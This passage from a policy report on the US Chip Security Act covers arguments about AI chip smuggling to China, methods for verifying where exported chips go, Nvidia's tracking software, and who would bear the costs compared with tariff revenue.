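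Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue mainly that BIS can't catch smugglers with its present tools. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. Brian Mast argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). At the same committee meeting, Huizenga presented the bill as an extension of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren also supports the bill and wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

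The scale of smuggling is a good reason to check chips after export, but a weaker reason to prefer any particular method. Audits of approved sites would satisfy the Chip Security Act but could miss most smuggled chips. Supporters who want to know which country each chip is in therefore need Commerce to choose timed replies.

According to the Center for AI Safety, trade associations call the technology untested and want years of further review. The later versions of the act answer some of the industry's objections. Commerce can vary the mechanism, must consult the industry and can't treat the act as an order to require new hardware or a kill switch. The objection about untested technology also looks weaker now that Nvidia is introducing some tracking itself. According to Faisal, the company announced in late November 2026 that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips)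 outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The software's records could support US government audits, though Nvidia would still be checking its own customers.

Huang's position on the bills has become less clear. At the Senate hearing, Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against the earlier measure and asked why Huang now supported it.

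### Who would pay

Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is less than the upper estimate for running a network of landmark servers for one year. The government would probably write the rules and review the results, while chip companies and their customers paid for most of the checking.

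Nvidia and AMD would have to supply the software and could raise their prices to cover the cost. TSMC would be exempt because it makes chips that other companies design. Cloud companies would have to install updates, answer questions about chips that failed a check, and perhaps admit auditors. Checks that use timed replies would cost little per chip.

Audits would divide the cost much less evenly. At the guessed price of $20,000 a visit, inspecting a site with 10,000 chips would cost $2 per chip, while inspecting a university's only server, with eight chips, would cost $2,500 per chip, close to a tenth of the price of an H200. If Commerce accepted only audits, many small foreign buyers might have to give up American chips or rent them from a large cloud company.

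A ban on sales can also cost revenue. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If all of them came through the United States and customs officials valued them at their sale price, the 25 per cent tariff would have raised about $600 million in three months, 50 times what the budget office expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government through 2031. The Blackwell ban wouldn't affect that revenue directly, because the government has never licensed Blackwell sales to China. But if Congress also used its new power to block H200 licences, Nvidia would lose the sales and the Treasury would lose the tariff revenue.
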